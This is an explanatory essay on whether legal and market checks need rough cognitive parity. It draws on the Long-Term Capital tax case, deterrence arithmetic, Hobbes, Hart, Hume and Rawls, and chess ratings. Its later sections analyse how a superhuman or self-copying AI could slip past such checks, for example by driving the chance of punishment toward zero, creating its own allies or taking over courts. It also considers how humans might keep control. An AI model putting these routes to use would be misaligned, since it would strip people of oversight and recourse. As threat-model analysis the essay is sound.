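# Rough cognitive parity among humans as a precondition for legal and market checks

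## The claim, and how legal and market checks work

Societies restrain selfish people and firms largely through outside checks. Regulators write rules and inspect books, courts punish, auditors refuse to sign accounts, and customers and lenders take their money elsewhere. Talented people work full time at getting around these checks, and the officials who face them usually earn less and often know less about the business. Still, the checks work well enough for strangers to trade with and lend to one another.

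One explanation for why legal and market checks work is that no human vastly out-thinks all the others. Another trained person can follow even the cleverest tax lawyer's schemes once someone has laid out the documents. *Cognitive parity* means that no party out-thinks the people and institutions that check it by so much that they cannot follow, foresee or answer what it does. The claim is that legal and market checks need cognitive parity, and so would fail against a mind far more capable than any person or organisation. Thomas Hobbes anticipated this idea when he started his case for the state from people's rough equality. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives a modern version in the context of AI, pointing out that corporations deal with rivals, governments and trading partners "of equal or greater intelligence".

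A *checker* is a regulator, court, auditor, competitor or customer whose actions restrain someone else. An *adversary* is a party that tries to gain what a check is meant to deny it, whether or not it breaks the law. The *capability gap* is the difference in problem-solving ability between them. It excludes differences in information, money and authority. This distinction matters because an official with the power to demand documents can beat a much more capable firm.

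### A hedge fund and its tax return

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and rich individuals. Two of its twelve founding principals, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, won the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on valuing options. Scholes had also co-written a textbook on tax planning. For 1997, the fund claimed a tax loss of about $106 million on shares it had sold for about $1.1 million.

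In *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States of America* (2004), the US District Court for the District of Connecticut traced the source of the loss. A company registered in the Turks and Caicos Islands, which paid no US tax, leased computers and trucks, sublet them and collected most of the rent in advance. It then swapped the leases and the cash for preferred stock, receiving roughly $1 of stock for every $100 it gave up. It also handed over the duty to pay rent on the leases, which helps explain the low rate. For tax purposes, the company treated the stock as having cost the full $100. It put the stock into Long-Term Capital's partnership in exchange for a stake, which it sold to Long-Term Capital about a year later. The fund now held shares with a tax cost a hundred times their value, so selling them created a loss on paper that nobody had suffered.

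The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, began an audit in 1999 and disallowed the loss. Long-Term Capital sued and lost on every point.

Nobody on the government's staff needed to match Scholes as a financial theorist, but the government also hired Joseph Stiglitz, who had won the Nobel Prize in 2001, as its expert witness. A believer in the parity claim can read the case as support, because the state could hire an expert of the same rank as its adversary. The points that defeated the fund were fairly simple, though. Long-Term Capital said that it had wanted the offshore company's investment for the management fees. Stiglitz answered that the fund had already closed to most new investors, which meant that it had judged such fees not worth having. Scholes himself conceded that the deal's profits looked very marginal, if there were any, once it bore all of its own legal costs.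 Both points can be understood without option theory. Finding the first may have required an economist of Stiglitz's ability, but the case alone cannot settle how much his ability mattered.

### The steps of a legal check

A *legal check* restrains through rules, detection, proof and sanction. It is a chain, and an adversary that breaks one link usually gets away.

A legal check first requires a rule. The main rule in this case came from judges, and it says that a court may deny a tax benefit when the transaction behind it changes nothing meaningful in the taxpayer's position except the tax bill. The rule's vagueness helps the checker, who does not have to foresee the particular scheme.

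Legal checks also require someone to notice the violation. Long-Term Capital reported its loss on a line of its tax return meant for income, under the label "Net Unrealized Gains", although it had sold the shares and had lost money on paper. Judge Janet Bond Arterton concluded that the fund was hoping to win the "audit lottery".

The next step is attribution, or linking the act to someone who can be held responsible for it. The stock had passed through the offshore company and several tiers of partnerships, and each transfer looked lawful on its own. As an alternative ground for the ruling, Arterton treated the whole chain as a direct sale of the stock to Long-Term Capital. On that view, the fund's tax cost was the price it had paid, so the loss disappeared.

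In this case, the government could rely on legal authority instead of intelligence when it came to proof, where the capability gap might be expected to hurt it most. Stiglitz suspected that the fund had paid for its tax benefit through hidden fees, but he testified that such fees are hard to detect and declined to say whether it had paid any. The government won without establishing whether it had. US law generally puts the burden of proof on the taxpayer, and Long-Term Capital failed to shift it, partly because it had never given the IRS a presentation by Scholes that it said it could not find.

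As a sanction, the fund lost the deduction and owed penalties at a top rate of 40 per cent. It argued that it had relied on its lawyers, but Arterton found that one firm's opinion largely assumed what it needed to show. The firm had charged a $400,000 premium for that opinion, on top of more than $100,000 in hourly fees. Sanctions can also influence people outside the case. The Justice Department announced the result the same day, and O'Connor (2004), in *Statement of Eileen J. O'Connor*, warned that unreasonable legal opinions would not protect investors from penalties.

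The last step is revising the rule. The government also won the case on appeal, and the law-review article *Taxpayer Civil Penalty Protection* places the case at a critical point in a longer trend of tightening. It predicts that if the trend continued, taxpayers would in many cases lose the protection that professional advice had given them. In 2010 Congress wrote the judges' doctrine into the tax code. Revision allows a slow checker to lose at first and win later, but only if the checker can survive the first loss and gets another chance.

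### The steps of a market check

A *market check* restrains a firm because its customers, lenders and employees can go elsewhere and rivals can compete for them. No one has to prove anything for this to work. Customers compare what they get with what others offer, and leave if they find something better. New firms enter markets where profits are high and compete those profits away. Lenders who lose confidence stop lending or take control of the firm.

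Long-Term Capital also faced this kind of check. Its gross returns were above 57 per cent in both 1995 and 1996, and outsiders paid existing investors a premium to get in. The fund deliberately slowed withdrawals, at first locking up new money for three years and later letting investors take out a third of it each year. By the summer of 1997 it was telling them that opportunities had shrunk and that they should expect returns in the mid-teens, as one would expect if others were moving into the same trades. In September 1998, after the fund had suffered enormous losses, a consortium of banks took it over and made it cash in $104 million of deferred fees to pay down debt.

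A lender can do this without understanding the borrower's trades better than the borrower does. The lender only needs to see that the money is running out, but by then much of it is gone. Market checks also protect only what the other party cares about. The tax shelter took money from the Treasury, not from the fund's customers, so the customers had no reason to leave over it.

### When punishment deters

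Most of the restraint that a legal check provides happens without a trial, because people expect the punishment and hold back. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their standard way of thinking about this. He did not take obedience to law for granted and treated the offender as someone who weighs costs and benefits. For an offender who cares only about the expected sum of money, the condition is short:

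probability of punishment × penalty > gain

The penalty here includes everything that punishment takes away, including repayment of the gain. Suppose a fraud brings in $10 million and the penalty is $40 million. The fraud is deterred only if the probability of punishment exceeds 10/40, or 25 per cent. If superior cunning cuts that probability to 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls to $4 million and the fraud is profitable. To restore deterrence, the penalty must exceed 10/0.10, or $100 million.

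The probability is itself a product, because detection, attribution and proof must all succeed. Suppose detection succeeds in 50 per cent of cases, attribution in 90 per cent of those detected, and proof in 80 per cent of those attributed. The overall probability is then 36 per cent, well above the threshold. An adversary that lowers each rate by a third brings it below 11 per cent. Moderate advantages at every step compound into a large one overall, which is a reason to take even modest capability gaps seriously.

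Raising the fine to offset a low probability of punishment adds little to the cost of imposing it, but the required fine grows as the probability shrinks. At 1 per cent it is $1 billion, and at zero no fine is large enough. A court also cannot collect more than the offender has. One of Long-Term Capital's principals testified that the firm had a net worth of about minus $60 million by the time it sued in July 2001. In these terms, the parity claim is that a large enough capability gap pushes the probability of punishment so close to zero that no collectable penalty can make up for it. Economists have studied a milder version of the problem. The bibliography of the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics entry *Optimal Enforcement* lists a 1993 paper by Lucian Bebchuk and Louis Kaplow on the best sanctions when some people are better than others at avoiding detection.

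If the hedge fund is caught, it repays the tax plus 40 per cent, so the total penalty is 1.4 times the gain. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, deterrence then requires a probability of punishment above 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent. It seems unlikely that any tax authority catches seven in ten well-hidden shelters. If so, many firms stay honest for other reasons, perhaps reputation, fear of personal disgrace or conscience, and an AI system might have none of these.

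### The argument in premises

A *superhuman system* is an AI system that outperforms the best humans and human organisations at most cognitive tasks, including strategy.

1. Legal and market checks restrain selfish humans.
2. They do so only because the capability gap between adversary and checker is small.
3. A superhuman system would open a large capability gap.
4. So legal and market checks would not restrain a superhuman system.

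Enforcement records and estimates of how much fraud and avoidance goes unpunished both bear on the first premise. The estimates matter because enforcement records leave out schemes that no checker caught. The Long-Term Capital opinion, for example, exists only because the scheme came to light.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is also the hardest to test. Everyone agrees that humans are roughly equal in ability compared with the distance to a superhuman system, so parity and working checks have always appeared together. This doesn't show how much, if at all, the checks depend on parity. It would help to compare fields where adversaries are much more skilled than their checkers with fields where they are not, keeping money, information and authority as similar as possible. The premise gains support if checks weaken steadily as the skill gap widens, and loses support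 if less skilled checkers reliably restrain far more skilled adversaries. Either result would come from within the human range of ability, so applying it to superhuman systems would be an extrapolation.

The third premise is close to true by definition if the checkers are unaided humans. The open questions are how large the gap would be, how soon it would come, and whether the checkers would have comparable AI of their own. Measurements of current systems are relevant to the first two questions.

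AI systems in late 2026 are not yet superhuman in everything. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) tested public models for METR, an evaluation nonprofit that grades tasks by how long they take a person. Recent models can finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR's staff reportedly found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research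 group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Forecasts diverge widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI systems as researchers than the best human team without AI. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) counters that the tasks AI handles inside OpenAI and Google are 33 to 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

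The conclusion follows from the second and third premises only if "only because" is meant strictly. The observations about humans could all be correct and the conclusion still false if something other than parity, such as the power to withhold something the system needs, can also make a check work despite a large cognitive gap. The argument also concerns a system that wants something the checks would deny it. Whether a superhuman system would be such an adversary depends on its aims, which the four steps don't cover.

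## Rough equality as a condition of law in Hobbes, Hume, Hart and Rawls

The idea that law depends on a rough balance between people appears in the theories of four philosophers, from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to John Rawls in the twentieth, but they used it for different purposes. Rough equality might explain why people need law, why law can restrain them, or why they owe one another justice. The parity claim is only about whether law can restrain people, so an argument that equals need law, or owe each other justice, supports it indirectly at best. The parity claim is also about intelligence, whereas these philosophers wrote mostly about power, meaning the ability to hurt, dominate or resist someone.

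### Why equals need law

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers what life would be like without a government. He argues that people are by nature so equal overall that nobody can claim a benefit that others couldn't claim too. He grants that some are stronger or quicker-minded than others, but says the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who face the same danger.

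Hobbes finds people even more equal in mind than in bodily strength. He argues that prudence, or practical good sense, comes from experience, and that people who apply themselves equally to something for the same time gain equal experience of it. He also says that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, which he takes as a sign of equality because contentment usually indicates an equal division. This is weak evidence, since people who overrate themselves would be just as content.

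Hobbes also makes a large exception for science, by which he means skill in reasoning from general rules, because very few people have it, and those few have it only in a few things. Valuing an option or designing a tax shelter takes roughly this kind of skill. His claim that people are about equal in good sense is therefore compatible with most of them being unable to match Myron Scholes at such tasks.

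Hobbes argues that equality makes people dangerous to each other. Because they are about equally able, they are about equally hopeful of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they can't share, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to band together and take it, and the new owners then face the same threat. The most reasonable defence is to strike first, using force or trickery to master everyone who might become a danger. Even people who would happily live within modest bounds have to do this, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake. The result is a war of everyone against everyone, in which fighting need not be constant but nobody can count on peace. People escape it by setting up a common power strong enough to frighten them all.

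In this argument, equality mainly explains why people need law. If one person could master all the others for good, the contest would end without any agreement. Hobbes discusses something like this in chapter 17, where he says that a ruler can gain power by natural force, and he counts the result as a commonwealth too. His examples are a father who could destroy his children if they refused to obey, and a conqueror who spares the defeated on condition that they submit. So in his theory, government can still exist under great inequality, but the inequality determines who governs.

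The phrase about confederacy makes Hobbes's equality partly collective, because a weak person needs allies to match a strong one. The number needed depends on "comparison with the enemy we fear", and a group is large enough once its enemy no longer sees a clear enough advantage to risk an attack. The allies must also act together. Hobbes warns that when each member of a multitude follows their own judgement, they get in each other's way and can lose to "a very few that agree together".

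Both of the weak person's methods also depend on intelligence, although Hobbes doesn't say so. A secret plot works only if the victim fails to foresee it, and an alliance works only if the enemy can't trick its members or turn them against each other. The weakest can kill the strongest partly because the strongest is not vastly cleverer, so Hobbes's argument assumes something like cognitive parity. This is probably the best support any of the four philosophers gives the parity claim.

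Equality matters in a different way once the state exists. The sovereign holds so much of the subjects' combined strength that it is far stronger than anyone it checks, and fear keeps them in line. This works as long as no subject or small group can outmatch the strength that everyone else has handed over.

### Why sanctions can work

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used rough equality in an argument about how legal systems operate. In the chapter *Laws and Morals* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he asked which rules any society must have if its members want to survive. He derived them from five plain facts. People are vulnerable to attack, approximately equal, only moderately generous, short of resources, and limited in understanding and willpower. These facts give them reason to adopt rules against violence, some form of property and a way of making binding promises.

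Each of the five facts could have been false. Hart observes that if people had shells that protected them from each other, one obvious reason for a rule against killing would disappear. People might also have been far from equal, with some immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep. Those people would have had much to gain from aggression and little from compromise.

Hart defines equality explicitly in terms of domination. No individual can subdue the others for more than a short time without anyone's cooperation, since even the strongest have to sleep. Hart accepts that people differ in strength and agility, "and even more in intellectual capacity", whereas Hobbes thought minds were more equal than bodies. A person can be far more intelligent than everyone else and still be approximately equal in Hart's sense, as long as the intelligence doesn't give them that sort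 of control.

Like Hobbes, Hart thinks equality makes mutual restraint necessary. He also thinks it helps explain why punishment works, which is much closer to the parity claim. Most people see the benefits of the rules and would keep them willingly, but some will enjoy everyone else's restraint while breaking the rules themselves. Sanctions exist so that people who obey willingly don't lose out to those who wouldn't. They can succeed because the law-abiding are normally stronger than "any likely combination of malefactors". If some people were vastly more powerful, and didn't need others to leave them alone, the lawbreakers might be the stronger side. Trying to punish them would then fail, and would be at least as dangerous as the crimes. The weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. Since resources are scarce, Hart expects this to produce several rival strongmen,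 who would sometimes fight and sometimes keep an uneasy peace.

The comparison is between two coalitions, so a single brilliant offender is no threat while the courts, the police and most of the population are on the other side. Hart assumes that this majority can tell who has broken the rules. A large capability gap would undermine that assumption before it affected the balance of force, perhaps long before.

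Law can also survive great inequality between groups, but it may then protect only the stronger one. Hart notes that slave owners could be sensitive to one another's interests while treating their slaves as objects, and he names Nazi Germany and South Africa as more recent parallels. A legal system has to protect some people, or nobody would uphold it willingly, but it need not protect everyone. How large a group the rulers can hold down depends on their weapons, solidarity and discipline, and on how well their victims can organise. So an overwhelmingly powerful party might not need to defeat the courts if it could take them over.

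### States as the unequal case

Hart took his real example of inequality from relations between states, which differ vastly in strength. He wrote that for centuries these differences had made organised sanctions impossible and had confined law to matters that didn't affect "vital" issues. He left open whether atomic weapons would make states more equal in strength once every state could get them.

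His next chapter defends international law as real law despite its lack of organised sanctions. *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart* (Payandeh 2010) summarises his argument that individuals need sanctions because they are about equally strong and have many chances to injure each other, whereas states have stronger reasons to hold back even without sanctions. Violence between states is public, other states may join in, and nobody can predict how a war will go. Sanctions would add little to these deterrents and couldn't guarantee that the most powerful states obeyed.

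*Is Coercion Necessary for Law?* (Raponi, 2015) contrasts enforcement against individuals with enforcement against states. Police can arrest a person with little risk to others, whereas military or economic action against a state harms people who had no part in the violation and may have opposed it. A seller of defective products can find new customers, or move away and trade under another name, but a state can hardly do this, and it needs good relations with other states in future. Raponi concedes that such pressures may have less effect on very powerful states and on states that depend less on others.

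*International Law*, a critical essay written 50 years after Hart's book, finds both insight and obtuseness in his chapter on the subject, and counts his discussion of missing sanctions among the insights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, international law still has no system of enforcement comparable to those of developed domestic legal systems. States traditionally relied on "self-help", meaning they enforced their rights on their own.

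Still, the comparison can't show that inequality causes the difference. States are also few and easy to watch, and punishing them hurts bystanders, so sanctions might play a smaller role between states even if all were equally strong. Payandeh also objects that Hart compared international law almost entirely with private and criminal law and neglected constitutional law. Constitutional law restrains governments, which control the police and the army, and Raponi gives it as an example of law that works without coercive sanctions. If Raponi is right, a legal check can sometimes hold against the most powerful party in a country.

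States are also a poor test of cognitive parity because, although they differ enormously in wealth and weapons, people run all of them. A small country's diplomats and lawyers can usually understand what a large country is doing and object in public, even when they can't stop it. International law therefore shows roughly what happens when parties of similar intelligence have unequal power. Punishment becomes rare or one-sided, although states still treat many of the rules as binding. We can learn little from international law about a party that others would be strong enough to stop if they understood what it was doing.

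### Whether people owe justice to the powerless

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that justice depends on rough equality. By justice he meant mainly the rules that secure people's possessions, which he thought people have because they are useful. They would be useless if goods were unlimited or desperately short, or if everyone were perfectly generous or utterly wicked. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they can't resist us or ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, quotes the passage in full. Hume concludes that humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing that we wanted, and our kindness would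 be "the only check" on us.

Hume reasons that restraint has to be of some use to those who practise it. Where the weak can do no harm, the strong suffer no inconvenience from taking what they like, so rules of property would never arise between them. Hume mentions the creatures' minds as well as their bodies, but intelligence seems to count only for what it enables them to do. On this account, justice would cover a dull creature that could hurt us but not a brilliant one that had no means of retaliating.

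One worry about superhuman AI is that humans would be in the position of the creatures in Hume's passage, unable to make their resentment felt and forced to rely on the system's kindness. On Zagorac's reading of Hume, people can feel for any sentient being, but they seldom act on the feeling outside a narrow circle of family, friends and associates, and not reliably within it. Zagorac was writing about human kindness, though, and an AI system might have more kindness than people do, or none.

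The main objection to Hume is that we owe justice to the powerless too. If he were right, slave owners who crushed their slaves thoroughly enough would no longer owe them justice. Depending on how readers interpret Hume's criteria, those excluded might include animals, women, children, people with disabilities or future generations. Hume's defenders answer that he excluded such beings only from justice, not from morality as a whole. Zagorac finds this protection too weak because, apart from a few duties such as those of parents to their children, Hume treats benevolence as a praiseworthy virtue that the weak can't demand.

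The objection looks right as a point about ethics. But the parity claim is about what people can enforce, and an enslaved person has a claim to freedom whether or not any court will uphold it. Hart separated moral claims from legal enforcement. He thought that denying basic protection to a class of people is immoral and unjust, and also that legal systems had often done it. A defender of the parity claim can say the same, but must then give up Hume's view of what the strong owe the weak. The defender can still keep Hume's observation that the strong have little selfish reason to hold back when nobody can make them.

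The observation also needs qualifying, because the law protects many people who could not defend themselves, such as young children. Other adults enforce the rules on their behalf. Rough equality has to hold between the wrongdoer and whoever is willing to step in, however weak the victim is. If the wrongdoer is powerful enough, there might be nobody able to step in.

### Rawls and artificial persons

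The American political philosopher John Rawls listed rough equality among the "circumstances of justice", the background facts that make cooperation both possible and necessary. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, quote the passage from *A Theory of Justice* in which he describes these circumstances. People live in the same territory at the same time, and resources are moderately scarce. They are "roughly similar in physical and mental powers", or at any rate none of them can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and anyone's plans can be blocked if the others unite.

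Rawls mentions mental powers, but the words "at any rate" show that his real condition is the absence of domination, and similar minds are one way of meeting it. Intelligence also affects whether people can block each other's plans, since they can rarely block a plan they haven't discovered or can't understand.

Rawls avoids Hume's difficulty by basing equal standing on two capacities rather than on power. A person needs a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Someone who has both is owed justice however weak they are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read the circumstances of justice as explaining why people who care about their own interests would find it rational to accept fair rules, not as settling who is owed justice.

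Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, writing in July 2026, argue that an AI system could in principle have both capacities, and so be a person by Rawls's standard, without being able to feel anything. They don't think current systems qualify. But even a system that qualified might not be roughly equal to humans in power, because rough equality depends on having a human body. People are unavoidably vulnerable. They die, remain the same identifiable individual throughout their lives, and can't be in two places at once. An artificial person could easily copy itself, merge the copies, restore itself from an earlier version and continue indefinitely. Only the supply of computing power would limit its numbers. It could also act far faster than any human. They call it "an open question" whether such a person would be our rough equal in Rawls's sense.

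Scarcity might not give humans and artificial persons a reason to cooperate either. An artificial person would need computing power and energy instead of food and shelter. Data centres use resources that people also need, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suspect that this may not be enough to make humans and artificial persons depend on each other. They recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city. Without that dependence, a system could be capable of cooperating fairly but have no self-interested reason to agree to it.

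None of this requires superhuman intelligence, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are discussing systems with roughly the general abilities of an ordinary person. Copying alone would undermine much of Hobbes's argument, in which the weak match the strong by joining together. A system that can copy itself can create its own allies, and these might well coordinate better than a crowd of human strangers. Unlike Hart's strongest man, it would not have to sleep. So cognitive parity may not be sufficient for legal checks to work, whether or not it is necessary.

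A system that runs in data centres has weaknesses that people lack. People can cut off its electricity or seize its machines, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that artificial persons could be harmed and destroyed in ways specific to them. How much these weaknesses protect humans depends on who controls the machines. If humans keep control, even a very capable system could remain vulnerable to attack, as Rawls's condition requires.

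Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that political philosophy needs new principles for a society containing both kinds of person. They ask whether the two could share one constitution, or whether they would live as separate groups under something like the law between peoples. The second arrangement would resemble the relations between states that Hart described. Both sides might obey most of the rules for their own reasons, but neither could count on punishing the other over anything it considered vital.

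## What cognitive parity means, and how far it holds among people

Hobbes thought people's minds were even more equal than their bodies, but Hart thought minds were less equal than bodies. Who is right depends on which people we compare and what we measure.

Under cognitive parity, checkers can follow, foresee and respond to what an adversary does. They can often do their job without foresight, as the tax authority did against Long-Term Capital. Losing the ability to follow is much worse, because a checker who can't work out what the adversary did, even with all the records, can only guess or forbid everything it doesn't understand.

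### Advantages other than intelligence

Parties can be equal in intelligence and unequal in information, speed, money, numbers or authority. The buyer and seller of a used car may be equally clever, but only the seller knows whether the gearbox is faulty. The reverse is also possible, as when a beginner plays chess against a world champion and both have the same information because they can see the whole board.

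A trading program that follows a simple rule can place thousands of orders before its supervisor has read one, so a supervisor who understands the rule perfectly can still be too late to intervene. Speed is the hardest of these advantages to separate from intelligence, though, because a lawyer who could fit a year's preparation into one afternoon would be a better lawyer the next morning.

A law professor in a dispute with her landlord may know more law than the landlord's solicitors and still give up because she can't afford an appeal. An inspectorate may employ people as able as anyone in the industry but have only one inspector for every thousand firms. The less able party often has more authority. For example, a chess arbiter can disqualify either player, even if both would beat the arbiter at chess.

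People can also use one of these advantages to gain another, as when they use money to hire clever people or authority to obtain information. So when a check fails, we can't blame a capability gap until we have ruled out the other explanations. This is difficult when comparing banks with their regulators, since the banks have more money and better information as well as, perhaps, abler staff.

### Who has to be near whom

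The claim that humans are roughly equal in intelligence could mean several things. *Universal parity* means that every human is close in intelligence to every other. *Matched parity* means that the best adversary is close to the best checker available to oppose it. *Collective parity* means that the best adversary is not far ahead of all its checkers acting together.

The argument about superhuman systems needs collective parity, because an adversary who can outwit each official individually can still be caught if the officials can work out the scheme together. Matched parity matters mainly where checkers can't pool their efforts, as when one auditor has to decide alone whether to sign the accounts. The word "available" is important too, because even the world's best economist can't help a government that can't hire him.

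Parity in this sense only has to hold in one direction, because checkers who are far cleverer than the adversary do not weaken the check.

Collective parity is a modest condition that human adversaries rarely break, so it is easier to believe that human checks depend on it. But an AI system that is cleverer than any single person may not break it either, because it would have to out-think the tax authority, the courts, the expert witnesses and the rival firms combined. Someone who relies on collective parity when discussing humans, and then argues from the AI being smarter than any human, is using "parity" in two different senses.

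### How able are the likely adversaries?

Heads of large companies have the means and the motive to get around checks, so it is useful to compare them with the professions that supply the checkers. Sweden used to conscript nearly all young men, and its military tested them at age 18 on reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched these scores with later occupations for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company between 2004 and 2010.

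The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had a higher cognitive score than 83 per cent of the men. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5 per cent. The averages below come from Adams and colleagues and use a scale from 1 to 9.

| Group | Mean cognitive score | Number of men |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.49 | 9,384 |
| Chief executives, large companies | 7.16 | 148 |
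| Engineers | 7.11 | 39,567 |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6,192 |
| Finance professionals | 6.32 | 8,823 |
| Chief executives, small companies | 6.02 | 21,937 |
| All men | 5.15 | 1,268,176 |

One point on this scale is half a standard deviation, so the large-company executives lead the lawyers by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Scores within each group vary far more than that. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen lawyer would outscore a randomly chosen large-company executive about four times in ten.

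The executives stood out more in an interview with a psychologist, who rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median large-company executive was rated above 92 per cent of the men. These qualities probably help a person facing an investigation, and a test of reasoning does not measure them.

This is fairly good evidence that ordinary professionals can generally follow the reasoning of the people who run big companies. The study covers only men, however, and has no separate figures for judges or regulators. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous adversaries, because it describes typical executives, not the few who design elaborate frauds. The top score also covers about 4 per cent of the population, so it can't distinguish someone who is one in thirty from someone who is one in a million.

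### From ranks to gaps

Scoring above 83 per cent of men is a rank, and so is an IQ score. An IQ test compares a person's performance with everyone else's and converts the result to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, warns against treating the scores as units like inches or grams, which start from a true zero. A person with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

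Equal differences in IQ score may not be equal differences in ability. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* classes the scores as ordinal at best, meaning they only rank people. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives the Mohs scale of mineral hardness as an example of an ordinal scale. The scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, but a step from 9 to 10 need not be the same increase in hardness as a step from 3 to 4.

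The IQ scale also has a practical upper limit, because it ranks people against each other. If scores are normally distributed, only about one of the world's eight billion people would score above 195. Saying that a superhuman system had an IQ of 1,000 would mean very little, because there would be nobody to rank it against.

The parity claim is about how much more one party can achieve against another, and chess has a measure of that. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, the stronger player's expected score depends only on the lead in rating points, *d*:

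expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99.

Suppose a dispute between a fraudster and a regulator worked like this, without draws. In the first section's fraud example, deterrence required a probability of punishment above 25 per cent. If the fraudster leads by 200 points, the regulator has a 24 per cent chance of winning, so the fraud is barely profitable. Repeated fraud improves the regulator's chance of winning at least once. A fraudster who leads by 400 points has only about a 39 per cent chance of getting away with all ten of ten separate frauds. With a lead of 800 points, the chance is about 91 per cent.

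Universal parity plainly does not hold in chess. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, lists Elo ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. The highest human rating ever recorded is 2882. If the Elo formula holds over such large gaps, a beginner could expect to win about one in 160,000 games against the strongest human.

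The best chess program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558, 676 points above the human record. Human and machine ratings come from different pools of players, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that the best human would score about two points in a hundred games against the program. The 676-point gap is slightly smaller than the gap between a professional and an average player. A superhuman adversary would therefore need only a lead as large as some people already have over others, provided it had that lead over everyone who could be called in to help.

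### Why a dispute is not a chess game

The two sides in a legal check, unlike those in chess, often start with unequal forces. In Go, the weaker player can receive extra stones to offset a difference in skill. The blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, recalls that in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old child with an 11-stone handicap in the program's favour. The power to demand documents, or a rule that makes the taxpayer prove the case, gives the checker a similar advantage. A large enough handicap can make up for a large gap in skill, but nobody knows how large a gap legal authority can offset.

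The parties to a real dispute also have some choice about the rules they compete under. An adversary can move to another country or choose which rule to contest, and a legislature can change the rules during the dispute. A single rating can't measure ability across such different contests, because someone who is brilliant at valuing options may be a poor witness.

Games also differ in how much they reward extra intelligence. Researchers solved draughts in 2007, so no opponent, however clever, can beat a player who follows the solution. Some legal duties, such as paying a fixed rent on a fixed day, may be almost as simple. Tax and financial regulation seem closer to chess, or deeper, since a clever party can invent new moves.

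### Is the human range narrow?

Supporters of the parity claim often say that differences between people look large only because we usually compare people with each other. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, drew a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near one end. He argued that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts with minor adjustments, so the distance between them is tiny "in the space of brain designs". On this view, an AI system could go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly.

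The main evidence against rough cognitive parity among people is how long machines have taken to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from a beginner's rating in 1957 to above the best human's in 2006. Go programs took more than 30 years, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts (2020) reports that draughts programs also took over 30 years, and that programs for the video game StarCraft took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. Image recognition programs crossed this range much faster. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that they took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one.

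AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. It also reports that in one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* similarly argues that the median practitioner of many skills is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

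AI Impacts suggests that harmful mutations partly explain why such similar brains perform so differently, since breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse. Alexander suggests that the reason may instead be that human brains evolved for other purposes, and most people can apply only a small part of their capacity to a task like chess. If either is right, Yudkowsky can be correct about brain design and still be wrong about performance. The parity claim is about performance, so the evidence that performance varies widely seems more relevant to it.

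A wide range of human ability doesn't tell us how far ability can extend beyond the best humans, and AI Impacts explicitly leaves that question aside. In chess, it extended well beyond them. The range matters more for timing, because if AI crossed it slowly, the people who check AI systems would get years of practice with systems about as able as themselves.

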